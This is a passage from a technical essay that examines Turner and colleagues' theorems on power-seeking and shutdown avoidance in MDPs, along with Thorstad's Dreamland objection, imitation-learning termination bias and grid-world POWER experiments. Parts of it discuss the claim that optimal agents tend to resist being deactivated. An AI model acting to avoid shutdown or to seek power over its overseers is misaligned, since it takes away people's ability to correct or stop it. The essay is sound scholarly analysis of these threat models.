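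Permuting the states leaves an IID prior unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and the theorem's claim about most members of the orbit reduces to an inequality between two probabilities. Other priors can have larger orbits. Suppose we are certain that L has reward 1 and every other state has 0, so left is optimal. In the fork with the corridor, this prior has seven versions, one for each state that could hold the reward. Right is optimal in four of them (the hub, A, B and C), left is optimal in two (W and L), and the two tie when the reward is at the start. The theorem is correct about the seven versions together, but an agent with its reward in L will still go left.

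Turner and colleagues' example has a room on each side of the start, each with an entrance and two further states between which the agent can move. The agent can stay in either of these two states in the right-hand room, but in only one of them in the left-hand room. A third action leads directly to a terminal state. If we swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right, so the proposition applies. The extra place to stay makes going right more likely to be optimal. For a patient agent with uniform IID rewards, the probability is 0.471 for going right, 0.294 for going left and 0.235 for taking the third action.

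Turner and colleagues call these symmetries "hard-to-satisfy". The swap must reproduce every visit distribution exactly, including its timing. Our original fork fails because an agent that goes left reaches L in one step and stays there, and no state on the right allows this. We can repair this with the corridor, or by letting the agent wait in the hub. If it can wait there, the swap exchanges L with the hub, and P(left) is 1/2 − 3γ/10. Without such a repair, the proposition doesn't apply for γ strictly between 0 and 1, and the example with enormous penalties shows that its conclusion can be false. Turner and colleagues' results for γ = 1 are easier to apply because they compare only where agents end up.

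The condition about other routes is also needed. If we add shortcuts from the start directly to A, B and C and keep the corridor on the left, everything on the left still has its copy on the right, and the hub still leads to more endings than the corridor does. But the agent can now reach A, B or C directly, so it goes through the hub only if the hub's own reward is higher than those of all three endings. As γ approaches 1, the action that leads to the hub is optimal with probability 0.15, left with probability 0.25, and the three shortcuts with a combined probability of 0.6.

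### What counts as a separate ending

All these results depend on the number of states. If the same situation can be described as one state or as several, the preference for going right may come from the description.

Suppose A, B and C differ only in ways that never affect reward, so all three always have the same reward. Their highest reward is then a single uniform draw with an average of 1/2, and P(left) = 1/2 at every discount rate. The three exits from the hub always tie, the tie rule divides the probability equally, and every policy has a coherence ratio of 1. If the three endings instead share one reward with probability q and have independent rewards otherwise, P(left) = 1/2 − (1 − q)γ/4. With q = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, this gives 0.455, so most of the effect is gone.

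Splitting L has the opposite effect. *MDPs are not subjective* considers the suggestion that the lone ending in its graph is really a million states that only look alike to us. A patient agent with IID rewards would then go to that side with probability above 99.999%. The post also quotes a critic who adds a record of past actions to the state, using the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog counts as part of the state, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, and every state has equal POWER.

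A small version of this trick works in the fork. We can add three buttons to the state the agent enters on the left, each of which only leaves a mark in a log. If the state includes the log, the buttons lead to three different endings instead of the same one, so the left side has the same structure as the right and P(left) is exactly 1/2. With ten buttons, the agent would be more likely to go left than right.

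Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same idea against arguments that AI systems will tend to resist being shut down. These arguments usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If a Dreamland of k states replaced L in the fork, a patient agent would enter it with probability k/(k + 3), which is 3/4 for nine states. Thorstad suggests filling Dreamland with harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

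Defenders of the theorem then face a dilemma. They can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to get an agent to retire. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this objection, but he points out that it gives up the state counting that produced the worry about shutdown.

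Turner answers the general worry by arguing that nobody is free to choose the states. An agent receives observations in one encoding and sends out actions in another. If its next observation depends only on its present observation and action, these encodings and the environment's dynamics together determine the MDP. The post's example is the game-over screen that appears after a ghost catches Pac-Man. Saying that this screen is secretly "5 googolplex different terminal states" makes a false claim about the encoding. If the claim were true, designers could write reward functions that distinguished all those screens, and optimal policies would tend to let the ghost catch Pac-Man.

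This is a good answer to the charge that the count is arbitrary. If an agent's inputs distinguish A, B and C, its reward function can distinguish them too, and an agent with a log in its state can have preferences about the log. But the answer depends on the encoding, because the dynamics alone don't determine how many endings to count. A, B and C each lead only to themselves, so we could merge them into one state without making the next state any less predictable. The merged model would still be a valid MDP, with one ending on each side and P(left) = 1/2. Anyone predicting the behaviour of an agent that nobody has built yet has to guess the encoding.

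The reply also doesn't specify the prior over reward functions. An encoding determines which differences a reward function can respond to, but it doesn't make the rewards independent. Two camera images that differ in one pixel are different states, but few people would expect a designer's reward function to give them unrelated rewards. This answers part of Thorstad's dilemma, because one can consistently expect rewards to vary a lot between three cities and very little between three ways of counting sheep, and so expect an agent to go to the cities. But that expectation depends on knowledge about likely reward functions and can't be derived by counting states.

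Splitting states can also change the baseline. Suppose three separate endings replace L, each with its own action at the start, and the hub still leads to A, B and C. For a patient agent the six endings are equally likely to be best, so the probability of choosing one of the three new endings is 1/2, up from 1/4 for L alone. A random policy now picks one of them with probability 3/4, because they take up three of the four starting actions. The coherence ratio is therefore 2/3 for the left policies and 2 for the right ones. When the log on the left created its three endings, a random policy still went left half the time, and every ratio was 1. Both changes give the left three endings and a 50% chance of being optimal, but going right is evidence that the policy came from URS only when each left ending has its own action at the start.

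## Pac-Man and the shutdown state: when sampled policies end in absorbing states

Every policy in the fork must end in one of four absorbing states. With IID rewards, a patient agent avoids any given one with probability 3/4. An optimal policy can therefore be unlikely to end in any particular absorbing state but still certain to end in one of them. The two are easy to confuse when the absorbing state is a player's death or an agent's shutdown, because avoiding one such state sounds like staying alive or active.

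### The long run as a distribution over states

In a deterministic environment, an agent with a fixed policy eventually returns to a state it has already visited, and then repeats the same loop forever. Staying in an absorbing state or any other 1-cycle is a loop of length one. Turner and colleagues describe where the agent ends up by its recurrent state distribution (RSD), the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Formally, this is the limit of (1 − γ)f(γ) as γ approaches 1, where f(γ) is the visit distribution. If the agent alternates between the two rooms, its discounted visits at γ = 0.9, multiplied by 1 − γ, give shares of 0.526 and 0.474, and both tend to 1/2 as γ rises. If it settles in B, the RSD is (0, 1), even if it started in A.

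A state that the agent visits only finitely often has a share of zero. Such states are called transient (*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, 2019). A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward times its share in the RSD, so transient states contribute nothing. Turner and colleagues call a policy average-optimal if, from every state, no other policy has a higher average reward.

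Under the average-reward criterion, an agent that takes ten thousand steps to reach the best ending does as well as one that takes two. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes average reward as the most selective criterion for environments in which every state recurs. But when an agent can enter an absorbing state, the states on the way there are transient, and policies that differ only in their route to the same ending earn the same average reward. Results about average-optimal policies therefore concern which ending the agent reaches. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect these results with optimality at discount rates slightly below 1.

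### Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that are available from the same state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′, so that swapping some pairs of states turns every RSD in D′ into one in D.
- No other non-dominated RSD gives time to any state that D or D′ gives time to.

If both hold, D tends to be average-optimal at least as often as D′, with "tends to" meaning the same as in Proposition 6.9. If D also contains a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse claim is false. The swap no longer has to match when states are visited, so the theorem covers the original fork, where L has no corridor in front of it. We can swap L with A and ignore the hub.

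A small example shows why the second condition matters. From the start, the agent can go to an absorbing state X or to a state Y. In Y it can stay or go to Z, and from Z it has to return to Y. It can therefore end up staying in X, staying in Y, or alternating between Y and Z. With IID uniform rewards, staying in X is best with probability 5/12 and staying in Y with probability only 1/3, although the two endings look like copies of each other. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.) If the rewards of X, Y and Z are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, staying in X is best. Swapping the rewards of X and Y doesn't make staying in Y best, because alternating between Y and Z then averages 0.85. If we put both of Y's endings into D, the second condition holds, and D is optimal with probability 7/12.

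Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to compare ending in a single 1-cycle with ending anywhere else. Suppose the agent can settle with certainty in either of two different states. Then, for most versions of any reward prior, ending somewhere other than the first state is average-optimal at least as often as ending in it. If the agent can also settle in a third state, the reverse claim is false. The proof swaps the rewards of the first two states. The theorem's second condition holds automatically because D here contains every other RSD.

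With IID rewards, the corollary alone shows only that a given ending is best at most about half the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) contains a quantitative version of the theorem. For IID continuous rewards, the argument that gave L a probability of 1/(n + 1) in the fork also shows that if the agent can settle in n + 1 states, each is the best ending with probability at most 1/(n + 1), since longer loops can only take probability away from these states.

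### Avoiding one death in Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the game's dynamics but drop its score and let the reward function vary. If the player goes left, they die immediately and the game stays on a game-over screen forever. Going left therefore rules out the thousands of RSDs that the other directions leave within reach. An average-optimal policy can go left only if the game-over screen is as good as any other ending. The corollary implies that it usually isn't, so average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of these reward functions don't resemble the game's score.

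In this model, the game-over screen shows the final configuration of the game, so dying later and somewhere else leads to a different absorbing state. That other death is one of the alternatives that make the first death unlikely to be optimal. The corollary applies to each game-over screen separately, so it gives no reason to expect the player to stay alive.

Turner and colleagues also warn that the corollary covers where agents end up, not what they pass through. In their example, the corollary implies that an average-optimal robot tends not to idle forever on a particular spot in the centre of a room, but the robot may still cross the spot or wait there for a while. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, however, so it must never enter one if it is to end up elsewhere. Since designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, they conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid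 shutdown in many such environments.

This conclusion requires that the agent be able to settle somewhere else with certainty. If each step instead carries a 1% risk of shutdown whatever the agent does, every policy ends in the shutdown state with probability one, so all policies have the same RSD and are average-optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that irregular randomness in an environment can make exact copies hard to find.

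Discounting restores the preference in this example. Suppose the agent can choose between shutting down at once, with a reward of z per step from then on, and going to a place with a reward of r per step until the 1% risk leads to shutdown. At γ = 0.9, the second choice is worth the same as a steady reward of 0.92r + 0.08z, which exceeds z exactly when r does. The risk therefore doesn't change how often immediate shutdown is optimal, even though the agent eventually shuts down either way.

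### Why short loops win

If shutdown is unlikely to be the best ending, the agent may stop in another state or keep moving. With rewards on states, the average reward around a loop cannot exceed the highest reward in the loop. If every state allows the agent to stay, an average-optimal agent therefore goes to the best state it can reach and stops there. With n reachable states and IID continuous rewards, it stops in each with probability 1/n and keeps moving forever with probability zero.

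Stopping is then some evidence that a policy came from URS. Take ten states, each with one action leading to each of the ten, itself included. A policy drawn by UPS sends the agent into a loop of length one with probability 0.37. An agent that is optimal for random state rewards always ends in one, so seeing an agent stop multiplies the odds in favour of URS by about 2.7. (The experiments with random ten-state environments count self-loops too.)

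If the agent cannot stay in some states, a longer loop can be the best ending, but the average reward of a longer loop varies less than the reward of a single state. A uniform reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, the average of two has 0.20, and the average of five has 0.13. All three distributions are symmetric about the same mean, so one staying state beats one longer loop half the time. With more candidates of each kind, the highest average is more likely to belong to a staying state, because those rewards vary more. The table gives the probability that the best ending is a staying state when the agent chooses among equal numbers of staying states and separate longer loops.

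| Number of each | Against two-state loops | Against five-state loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 96% |
| 100 | 96% | over 99.9% |

A well-connected environment usually has far more long loops than short ones. When rewards belong to transitions, this can outweigh the smaller variation in the long loops' average rewards. In *The min mean-weight cycle in a random network*, Mathieu and Wilson (2012) consider n points with a link from every point to every other. They draw an independent random weight for each link from an exponential distribution and look for the loop with the lowest average weight. If each link's reward is minus its weight, an agent that maximises average reward ends in this loop.

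A network of n points has about nᵏ/k loops with k links, so longer loops have many more chances to have an exceptionally low mean weight. As n grows, the probability that the best loop has two links tends to 0.117, compared with 0.062 for three links and 0.039 for four. The limits for all fixed lengths add up to only 0.469. In the other 53% of cases, the length of the best loop grows without limit as n grows, and *Supercritical minimum mean-weight cycles* (Ding, Sun and Wilson, 2015) shows that it is of the order of (log n)³.

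Mathieu and Wilson's network has no links from a point to itself, but their method extends easily to a network with such links. In the limit of large n, the best loop is then a self-loop with probability (1 + e⁻²)/4, or about 0.284, and its length grows without bound with probability 1/e, or about 0.368. Uniform rewards on transitions should give the same limits, since only links with rewards close to the maximum matter. In the two rooms with rewards on transitions, the patient agent settled in one room 71% of the time, compared with about 28% for the self-loop in the large network, so the tendency to stop becomes much weaker as the environment grows. If the rewards in the large network belong to states instead, the agent always stops.

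Long loops do less well in an environment like Pac-Man, where the player has at most four moves at each step. The ghosts keep moving, so the player can stay in one state only at a game-over screen. Suppose the rewards are IID uniform between 0 and 1 and the player can reach a thousand such screens. The best of them will have a reward of about 0.999. The probability that a given loop of 100 states has an average this high is about 10⁻²⁵⁸, while at most 4¹⁰⁰ paths of that length (about 10⁶⁰) start from any given state. There would therefore have to be at least about 10¹⁹⁸ possible starting states before a loop of 100 states was likely to match the best screen. Under this prior, a patient player almost always avoids the ghost on the left and later ends the game on the screen with the highest reward.

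As in the fork, this result and the claim that the player avoids the first death both depend on giving each ending a reward unrelated to the others. If all deaths had similar rewards, we would have to compare death as a whole with the best loop a living player can keep repeating.

### What the agent earns after shutdown

So far the absorbing states have had random rewards, like all the others. In practice, an episode often ends and the agent earns nothing more, which is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero at every step. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), many algorithms for imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning assume this zero reward, often implicitly.

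The probability that shutdown is optimal depends heavily on how its reward is set. Suppose the agent chooses once between shutdown and n places, each with its own action at the start. It stays forever wherever it goes, so the discount rate makes no difference as long as it is above zero. If shutdown's reward is drawn from the same IID continuous distribution as the places' rewards, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(n + 1). If shutdown's reward is always zero, it is optimal exactly when all n places have negative rewards. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ when the places' rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, the range that Xu and Rivera use. With its reward still at zero, shutdown is never optimal if the places' rewards are always positive, and always optimal if they are always negative.

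| Reward after shutdown | Rewards of the places | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | Coherence ratio of shutting down, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own IID draw | Any continuous distribution | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Zero | Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Zero | Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

In the first row, shutdown is rarely optimal only because there are many alternatives. A random policy chooses shutdown just as rarely, so avoiding it is no evidence of a goal. In the second row, avoiding shutdown is weak evidence of a goal. With ten places, an optimal policy avoids shutdown 99.9% of the time and a random policy 91% of the time, so seeing an agent avoid it raises the odds of URS by only about 10%. Shutting down is much stronger evidence against URS, because a random policy is about 90 times as likely as an optimal one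 to do it.

The first two rows differ because of how high the reward after shutdown can be. If that reward is fixed, shutdown is optimal with probability uⁿ, where u is the probability that a place's reward falls below it. A reward of zero gives u = 1/2. If the reward after shutdown is random, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average of uⁿ is 1/(n + 1). Nearly all of this average comes from draws where the reward after shutdown is near its maximum. To make shutdown optimal half the time, a designer would have to fix its reward, on the scale from −1 to 1, at about 0.87 with ten places and about 0.99 with a hundred.

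When each transition has its own reward, the number of actions available after shutdown affects the probability that shutdown is optimal. If an absorbing state has m actions that all lead back to it, the agent can repeat the one with the highest reward forever. If each of the n places has only one action that leads back to it, shutdown is optimal with probability m/(n + m). With ten places, increasing the number of actions after shutdown from one to four raises this probability from 1/11 to 4/14, even though the actions do nothing. If the reward depends only on the state, the extra actions make no difference.

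The last row of the table is consistent with Corollary 6.14, just as a reward known to be in L was consistent with Proposition 6.9. If we permute only the endings, just one of the prior's n + 1 versions gives the zero to shutdown, so most versions favour avoiding it. (How such a majority bears on an actual agent is a separate question, which comes up again with lopsided priors.) Turner and colleagues rely on this kind of majority when they conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. The majority gives no guidance to somebody who knows that every step carries a penalty that ends at shutdown.

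### Evidence from imitation learning

Research on imitation learning shows that these conventions affect trained agents as well as optimal ones. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner receives rewards for actions that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the first acts as a bonus for every step the learner survives and the second as a penalty.

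An environment with three states illustrates the problem. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The learner can instead return from the second state to the first and repeat the first step, which earns a reward each time because the expert took it. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is better than making one extra loop only if the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for the last. With an ideally trained discriminator, the first step's reward is about 63% of the last step's, so the learner does better by delaying the goal.

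In the clearest demonstration, Kostrikov and colleagues used no expert and fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, which gives a constant positive reward. If episodes never ended, all policies would be optimal under this reward. They used it to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, so policies differed in return only by how long they postponed the zero reward at the end. The robot reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than a robot trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

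A reward that can take either sign doesn't solve the problem by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's actions, so rewards are mostly negative and learners often end their episodes early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes two tests for this bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well in the second task and badly in the first, whatever it has learned from the expert.

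Kostrikov and colleagues address this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. This brings the learner closer to the first row of the table, where shutdown has its own reward. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With the positive reward and the usual zero for the absorbing state, the learner failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. With a learned reward for that state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. These rewards come from a discriminator, not a random draw, so we can't infer from the experiments how often a random reward function favours termination. But they do show that the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent ends its episode, even when the rewards contain no other information.

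The remedy also requires deciding how many endings to distinguish. Kostrikov and colleagues mark the absorbing state with a single indicator and set all its other features to zero, so the reward function gives every ending the same reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) criticises this for tasks where only some endings count as success, because one shared reward cannot make the agent seek those endings and avoid the others. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, each game-over screen shows how the game ended, so a reward function can give one death a higher reward than another. If we replaced all the screens with a single blank one, the player would have one absorbing state to avoid instead of thousands to choose from.

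## A three-ending detour: power and the chance of being optimal come apart

At the fork, going right was more likely to be optimal than going left, and it also led to a state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues write the word in capitals for their formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in general. It is easy to assume that the more powerful state must be the likelier choice, but one of their own examples shows otherwise. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

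### The definition

Let V*(s) be the best discounted return that an agent can get from state s under a reward function R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

We subtract R(s) because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The weights on the later rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest of the return into an amount per step. Suppose the hub has reward 0.2, its three exits have rewards 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and γ = 0.9. The best return is 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 9 gives 0.7, the reward of the best exit.

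For each reward function, we first find the best the agent can do, then average over the prior. If we averaged first and then optimised, every state would get the same score under IID rewards, because every policy earns the same on average.

When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has POWER 1/2, because the agent receives that state's reward forever, and the reward averages 1/2. A state with exits to two terminal states has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, and a state with three such exits has POWER 3/4. These values hold at every discount rate because the agent chooses at once and then stays where it is.

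Turner and colleagues prove that under IID rewards every state's POWER is at least the average reward, and equals it only if the agent's choices from that state cannot affect which states it visits. The upper limit is the average value of the largest reward when one reward is drawn for each state. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. Each of the two rooms therefore has a POWER of 2/3, the maximum for a two-state environment.

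Having to wait reduces POWER. If the agent must spend one step in a corridor before choosing among three endings, the corridor's POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. This exceeds the 2/3 from an immediate choice between two endings only when γ is above 2/3, so which state has more POWER depends on how patient the agent is.

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average. This definition applies to a single action in a single state. An agent that goes right at the fork moves to a hub with POWER 3/4 and then leaves for an ending with POWER 1/2. Turner and colleagues compare such an agent to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

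### Going north

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the agent starts by going north or north-east. For uniform IID rewards and γ → 1, north leads to a state with POWER 3/4, and north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3.

The following layout gives all four numbers. Going north takes the agent to a depot, where it can stay forever or move on to a hub. Going north-east takes it straight to the hub, which has exits to two absorbing states, A and B. The agent can end up in three places from the depot (the depot, A or B) but only two from the hub. However, going through the depot is a detour if the agent wants A or B.

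Going straight to the hub and then to the better exit has a value per step of t = (1 − γ)R(hub) + γ max(R(A), R(B)). Going north and staying at the depot is optimal exactly when R(depot) ≥ t, which has probability 1/2 − γ/6. If R(depot) is less than t, the agent should go north-east to the hub, because stopping at the depot would replace one step's worth of t with a smaller reward. The depot's POWER is the average of max(R(depot), t), which is 2/3 + γ²/12.

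| | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER after going north | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.750 |
| POWER after going north-east | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Probability that north is optimal | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.350 | 0.333 |
| Probability that north-east is optimal | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.667 |

The north state has more POWER at every positive discount rate, but going there is always less likely to be optimal. As the agent becomes more patient, the north state's advantage in POWER and its disadvantage in the probability of being optimal both grow.

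Closing the road from the depot to the hub makes the depot an ordinary absorbing state and lowers its POWER to 1/2. The probability that north is optimal doesn't change, because no optimal agent that begins at the start uses that road. The road raises the depot's POWER because POWER measures what an agent could do from the depot, but an agent at the start can already do most of those things more quickly.

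### How much and how often

The size of the gains explains the reversal. At γ = 0.99, when north is better, its average advantage is about 0.25 per step, because the depot has the highest reward of the three endings and the agent can reach it only by going north. When north-east is better, its advantage is only about 0.004, because an agent at the depot can still reach A or B one step later. POWER averages the size of the gains, so north's rare large gains outweigh north-east's frequent small ones, whereas optimality probability depends only on how often each action is better.

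The appropriate measure depends on when the agent learns its reward function. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that periodically receives a task from a known distribution, with downtime between tasks. It should spend the downtime moving to the state with the highest average optimal value, which under IID rewards is the state with the most POWER. Likewise, an agent that doesn't yet know its rewards should go north, whereas URS agents know theirs and mostly go north-east.

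Seeing an agent seek POWER can thus be evidence that its goal was not drawn at random. A random policy goes north half the time, and at γ = 0.9 an optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward does so 35% of the time, so seeing the agent go north multiplies the odds of URS by 0.7. If the agent then leaves the depot for the hub, the odds fall to zero, because no reward function on states makes that behaviour optimal without a tie.

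This result depends on the layout and the optimality criterion. Suppose the agent can't stay at the depot, and the third ending is a separate absorbing state beyond it. The depot then still has POWER 3/4 as γ → 1, but north and north-east are each optimal with probability 1/2, because a high enough reward at the depot makes the detour worthwhile. Under the average-reward criterion, the detour doesn't affect the agent's average reward. In the original layout, going north is then average-optimal for every reward function, and going north-east for only two-thirds of them.

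Turner and colleagues correctly use the example to refute the suspicion that optimal policies seek POWER "tautologically". Whether random reward functions usually lead to power-seeking depends on the environment, and in some environments they don't.

### When the two measures agree

At the fork, each ending lies on only one side, so no other route reaches the endings on the right faster. In any such fork where one side contains a copy of the other, POWER and the probability of being optimal rank the two sides in the same order (Proposition 6.9). If the agent is very patient, rewards are IID and the only loops are absorbing endings, the side with more endings has both more POWER and the higher probability of being optimal.

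The differences in POWER and in probability still vary in size. With 100 endings on one side and 10 on the other, POWER is 0.990 against 0.909, while the probabilities of being optimal are 0.909 against 0.091. POWER can't exceed 1 here, so a large difference in the number of endings may hardly affect it. A choice can therefore be nearly certain when the difference in POWER is small, and a larger difference can accompany the opposite choice, as at the depot.

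Even when two actions lead to separate regions, the one that seeks more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going up leads to an absorbing state, and going right leads through two further states to a choice between two endings. Going right seeks more POWER for every continuous IID prior. They then draw the rewards from a distribution in which the probability of a reward below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones, and set γ = 0.12. They report that going up is then optimal with a probability of about 91%.

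That figure can't be right for this layout. At γ = 0.12 the next state's reward has 88% of the weight, so the probability that staying in one place is optimal is only about 51% under the skewed distribution. With uniform rewards it is 49.8%. The counterexample still holds, but the effect is much smaller. Under the skewed distribution, a typical single reward lies above the mean, while an average of several rewards tends to lie closer to it. Staying in one place is therefore optimal slightly more than half the time, even though the other side is worth more on average.

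### Powerful for which goals

All the values so far assume that no state is more likely than another to have a high reward. Suppose instead that the fork's lone ending, L, is certain to have reward 1 and every other state is certain to have reward 0. L then has POWER 1, the most any state can have with rewards between 0 and 1, although an agent there has no choices left. The hub has POWER 0. L also has more POWER than the hub under some less extreme priors. If L's reward is uniform between 0.9 and 1 and all other rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, L has POWER 0.95 and the hub has POWER 0.75.

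This fits badly with the everyday meaning of power, which suggests an ability to do many different things. Under such a prior, POWER measures how well placed an agent is for the goals it is likely to have, so an agent that is likely to want to be in a locked room has high POWER there. Turner and colleagues' theorem, that states with more options have more POWER, is again a claim about most versions of a prior. If the single reward of 1 is placed in each of the fork's six states in turn, the hub has more POWER than L in three versions, L has more in one, and they tie in two.

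*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds a similar limit through philosophical argument. It examines instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival or resources. It argues that we can't always rank options by power without substantive information about an agent's final goals. However, it also argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

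The MDP version has a similar pattern. In the limit γ → 1, a state from which the agent can reach every ending with certainty has at least as much POWER as any other state, whatever the prior. We can compare L with the hub only after choosing a prior, because the endings reachable from one can't be reached from the other. Every ending reachable from the hub is also reachable from the depot, so in this limit the depot has at least as much POWER as the hub under every prior. Even so, a URS agent with IID rewards usually goes straight to the hub.

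### Agents that don't know the best policy

The definition of POWER assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy for any reward function. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues drop this assumption and use a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would follow. They average the value of that policy instead of the best possible value.

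The example has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An agent that explores randomly soon finds three of the five terminal states, but it will almost certainly never find the two that each require one exact action.

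With uniform rewards and γ → 1, the agent's POWER at the start is 1/2 while it acts randomly, 3/4 once it can choose the best of the three endings it knows, and 5/6 once it knows all five. The same calculation for the states on each side gives the other two columns.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts randomly | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
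| All but two endings | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| The whole environment | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

The partly informed agent has more POWER on the left, and the fully informed one has more on the right. Their behaviour differs in the same way because the fork leads to separate regions. The partly informed agent goes left for two-thirds of reward functions, and the fully informed one does so for two-fifths. An observer who knows the whole map could therefore think the partly informed agent is avoiding power when it is seeking it.

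This version of POWER also requires the agent to respond to its reward. Under IID rewards, any agent that follows the same policy for every reward function scores exactly the average reward, 1/2. So a system that always reaches one particular terminal state scores no better than one that acts randomly, even if that state is very hard to reach. The measure captures versatility, which is narrower than the everyday idea of power, since people also call a single-minded but highly capable agent powerful.

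### Empowerment

Empowerment, an older measure, needs no reward prior. Turner and colleagues take it from Salge, Glackin and Polani, who define it as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinct observations the agent can bring about at that step. The fork's hub has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and its endings have 0. Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose n, and that the result may never settle as n grows. For example, if a centre has four neighbours and each leads only back to the centre, an agent starting in the centre has 2 bits when n is odd and 0 when n is even. The centre's POWER under uniform rewards, by contrast, tends smoothly to 0.65 as γ → 1. Turner and colleagues also show that two states can have equal empowerment even though one gives the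 agent more control over the route. Switching to empowerment wouldn't remove the mismatch in the detour, however. For n of at least 2, the depot has 2 bits and the hub has 1, so north again ranks above north-east.

### Maps of grid worlds

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) continues a series of experiments from the company Gladstone AI that calculates POWER in larger environments. The agent can step up, down, left or right on a grid, or stay where it is. The experimenters draw each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and find an optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from those of its neighbours. They average over many reward functions and colour each cell by its POWER.

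On a 3 × 3 grid the centre has more POWER than the corners. We can check this for a very short-sighted agent, whose POWER is the average of the best reward one move away. It can choose among three cells from a corner (counting the one it is in), four from the middle of a side and five from the centre, so its POWER in those positions is 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 respectively.

The series then moves to a maze. For a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.01), POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it is roughly the same at all junctions. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), it concentrates around a few central cells. One junction is at least 10 steps from the bottom right corner, while another is within 7 steps of every cell. The two have about equal POWER for the short-sighted agent, but the second has more for the far-sighted one. An irregular 220-cell grid shows the same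 pattern, with many local peaks at γ = 0.1 and a few central ones at γ = 0.99.

"Concentrates" refers to relative differences in POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. As γ → 1, the POWER of every cell in a connected grid of n cells tends to n/(n + 1), because the agent can reach the best cell from anywhere and stay there. The series' animation across discount rates sets its colours by the highest and lowest values in each frame, so a strong colour contrast can represent a very small difference in POWER.

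The experimenters suggest that far-sighted agents might compete for the few most powerful cells, but say that this can't be determined from single-agent maps. They then model a human and a dominant AI on the same grid, and report that agents whose final goals don't conflict still tend, on average, to compete in how they value intermediate states. Because this result is about average values, the detour is a reason for caution in using it to predict what an agent with a particular goal will do.

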